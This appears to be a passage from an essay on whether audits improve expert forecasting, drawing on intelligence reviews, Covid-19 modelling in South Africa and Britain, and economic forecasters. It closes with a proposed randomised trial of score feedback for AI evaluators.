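After the failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 that reorganised the intelligence agencies and required a yearly review of the quality of their analysis. In 2007, the new Director of National Intelligence made accuracy an official standard for analysts. By 2016, the director's office was systematically checking whether the key judgments in the reports it reviewed had turned out to be right.

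That is close to a standing track-record audit, and more than a decade of it should show a trend. But no accuracy figures appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether American estimates have improved since Iraq. Michael Morell's comparison with baseball fielding does not cover any particular years.

Earlier reviews provide little evidence on whether audits improve later advice. In 1972 the agencies reviewed their most important estimates from 1967. Broad judgments had generally held up, while predictions of specific future weapons and force levels were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Neither this review nor the validity studies of the 1950s gave overall figures, so nobody can say whether the estimates of 1967 were more accurate than those of 1957.

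Smith's review of the Soviet estimates also shows that errors can be hard to correct even after their cause has been identified. Smith blamed the worst errors on a reluctance to expect change, but found no recurring tendency that the agencies could correct.

### South Africa's modellers and Britain's

Streicher and colleagues offer a more hopeful example, the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium. They argue that it made poor forecasts early in the pandemic, changed its methods and then did much better than SAGE when Omicron arrived. They are critics of SAGE, and Streicher had published a rival forecast, but one of them, Joel Hellewell, had belonged to a modelling team that advised SAGE. In November 2021, just before Omicron, Hellewell complained that modellers kept using "essentially unverified models" for each new wave.

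The consortium's own account, *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning* (Meyer-Rath, Hounsell and colleagues, 2023), confirms that the early projections were far too high.

| First wave in South Africa | Projection in May 2020 | Estimate in September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population infected | 82–88% | About 26% |
| Hospital beds at the peak | 72,000–78,000 | 8,000 in use, though 12,500 would have been needed |
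| Deaths | 40,000–44,000 by October | 37,000 by November |

The modellers had underestimated how strict the government's restrictions would be and how far people would follow them, and had assumed that everyone would be exposed in a single wave. An auditor who checked only deaths would have missed these errors, because the May model predicted about three times too many infections but used a risk of death per infection about a third of that in the September model, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Meanwhile, officials planning for hospital beds built three large field hospitals, but finished them so late that very few patients used them.

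The modellers changed their approach. In October 2020, officials urgently asked for projections of a second wave. The consortium refused because it did not know what was driving the new cases, and instead built a public dashboard to detect and track local outbreaks. In 2021 it added two-week forecasts of cases and hospital admissions, and returned to longer-range scenarios once it had better data. Its scenarios for the fourth wave suggested fewer admissions than in the third, even after it updated them for Omicron.

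Streicher and colleagues credit these results to learning from past errors and using several kinds of model. Meyer-Rath and colleagues also credit better local data and the changing questions that officials asked. They expected a mild fourth wave largely because so many South Africans had already been infected. When Omicron appeared, they held back their short-term forecasts of admissions because they did not know how many cases would end up in hospital. That was sensible, but it means the consortium succeeded partly by holding forecasts back. Neither account gives scores that would allow a fair comparison between waves, or between South Africa and Britain.

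British modellers also changed their projections as evidence arrived. Keeling and Dyson report that on 23 December 2021 SAGE discussed South African data suggesting that Omicron carried only 20% of Delta's risk of hospital admission, and an analysis of British data that put the figure at 65–89%. Some of the Warwick team's scenarios that month matched the eventual peak, and others were far too high. Keeling and Dyson write that the difficulty was choosing between them. Learning afterwards which scenario was best would help with the next wave only if the reason it was best still applied.

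Checking forecasts has since become routine in this field. Manley and colleagues list evaluations of American and European Covid forecasts as well as their own. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that the UK Health Security Agency's predictions of Covid and flu admissions were well calibrated. This may be a sign of progress, since England's Covid projections in 2022 had tended to be too high, but the newer forecasts looked only two weeks ahead, in a winter without a surprise on the scale of Omicron.

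### Economic forecasters

Official economic forecasters have faced regular checks for longer than epidemiologists have. The Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010 to make the British government's economic forecasts, has a legal duty to assess their accuracy every year. It repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover towards its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. Its annual reviews recorded the error, but it did not cut its assumption about productivity growth sharply until November 2017, and it cut it again in November 2025. Each year's miss could have meant that the recovery was only late, so the office knew about the error for years without knowing whether it would continue.

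The Bank of England had outside reviews of its forecasting in 2012 and 2024, the second by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Between the two, the Bank badly underestimated the inflation that passed 11% in October 2022. Bernanke found that other central banks and forecasters had made similar errors. The first review may have done some good, but larger errors followed it because the economy had become harder to predict. Regular audits therefore don't guarantee that errors will shrink. The Bank's record doesn't show that audits are useless, though, since nobody knows how the same forecasters would have done without them.

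### What happened to the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations

Four of Hallett's 19 recommendations on political decision-making concern SAGE or the publication of its advice. The UK government responded to each in March 2026.

| What Hallett asked for | What the government said |
|---|---|
| Representatives of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments at SAGE from the start of an emergency | Done. It will invite their chief scientific advisers as observers, and the UK's chief scientific adviser will decide who can participate fully |
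| A register of experts, refreshed through open calls | A register exists, and officials will improve how they select experts during 2026. They will only "explore options" for open calls |
| Routine publication of technical advice and minutes at the earliest opportunity | SAGE will publish papers and minutes "as and when appropriate". The government of the day will weigh the risks |
| Standard terms for advisers, covering their role, pay, support and security | Much of the support exists. Officials will update the terms by 2027 and write guidance on compensating employers |

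The government says it has carried out one of the four recommendations, and it has accepted parts of the others. Its caution about open calls is understandable, because somebody has to assess the applications and the register must be usable in a crisis. Its answer on publication is weaker, because "as and when appropriate" sets no deadline.

None of the 19 recommendations is to score SAGE's predictions. Hallett's suggestions about stating confidence and giving advisers feedback were not numbered recommendations, so the government did not have to answer them individually. It says only that it has passed the report's other findings to policy teams "for consideration". It will track its formal commitments on a public dashboard, but the dashboard will not measure whether SAGE's advice has improved.

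There is no good figure for how often British governments carry out inquiry recommendations, partly because few people check. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries since 1990. Even if governments carried out every recommendation, that would not show that later advice had improved, because SAGE could have a wider membership, better pay and faster publication and still underestimate the next epidemic.

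The government could get some evidence before then. In autumn 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far, with a report due in winter 2026. The organisers of an exercise can decide in advance how the simulated disease will spread. If advisers recorded their predictions during the next exercise, the organisers could score those predictions the same week. AI safety institutes could do the same in exercises about a dangerous model. A bad score would be worth knowing about before a real emergency, though a good score would show only that the advisers understood the organisers' scenario.

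### Why it is hard to show that an audit worked

An improvement after an audit may have another cause. Meteorological Technology International reports that wind speed accuracy in the Met Office's shipping forecast rose from 72% to 82%. It credits both better weather models and a system that checks each forecast and shows forecasters their errors. Both probably helped, but the rise does not show how much each contributed.

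The subject can also become easier or harder to predict. If AI progress settles into a steady trend next year, every evaluator's forecasts will look better, whether or not anyone has audited them. If several unexpectedly strong models appear, all the forecasts will look worse. Comparing each evaluator with a simple baseline removes only part of this problem. The baseline will also do better in an easy year, but experts may be able to improve on it more in some years than in others.

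Timing also makes an audit's effect hard to judge, because people tend to order audits after a bad year. Suppose an evaluator that gets about 16 of its 20 claims right in a typical year is unlucky once and gets only 12. The government orders an audit, and the next year the evaluator gets 16 right. The audit will seem to have worked even if it changed nothing. An evaluator can also raise its score by making easier claims, so the auditor should ask the same routine questions every year.

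Revising an estimate does not prove that it has improved. Within months, AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, but the next two models still exceeded the new trend.

### A test for AI evaluators

A fair test would show some forecasters their scores a year before others. For the first few months, staff at several AI evaluators would record probabilities for the same questions, such as whether a new model will pass a given test, without seeing any scores. Researchers would then randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups would keep forecasting, but one would receive its scores and a chart of its calibration every month, while the other would see no scores until the second year.

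Both groups would face the same models and surprises, so an easy or difficult year would affect them equally. Because both would keep a log, the difference between them would show the effect of the scores rather than of writing predictions down. In the second year, the researchers could stop sending scores to the first group to see whether its advantage lasted.

The difference might be small. For people working alone in the Good Judgment Project's second year, training improved the Brier score by 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 2, which is 0.015 on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that feedback helps as much, and that individuals' average scores for the year have a standard deviation of 0.03. By the usual formula, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is

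n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03/0.015)² ≈ 63

If people's scores in the first few months have a correlation of 0.7 with their later scores, adjusting for the early scores reduces the number of people needed to about 32 per group. That is still 64 people in all, nearly twice METR's staff, so several institutes and evaluators would have to take part. The international network of institutes could recruit them.

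Colleagues in different groups would talk to each other. If someone in the scored group discovers that everyone has been underestimating new models, the unscored group will soon hear about it, and the scores will look less useful than they are. Assigning whole organisations to each group would prevent this, but there are too few organisations for a reliable comparison. It would be better to assign individuals, ask them not to discuss their scores, and treat the result as a low estimate of the benefit.

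The same data could show whether teaching people by showing them their scores is worth the effort. The researchers could calculate a statistical correction from the unscored group's early forecasts and apply it to that group's later ones. If the corrected forecasts were as accurate as those of the people who had seen their scores, a ministry could get much of the benefit by correcting its advisers' forecasts with a formula instead of teaching the advisers.

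The researchers should also look for defensive behaviour in people's ordinary work, such as fewer claims with dates or wider ranges. Private scores may improve judgment, while public ones may make people cautious. Once everyone has received private scores for a year, the researchers could test this by publishing the scores of a randomly chosen half of the participants, with their consent.
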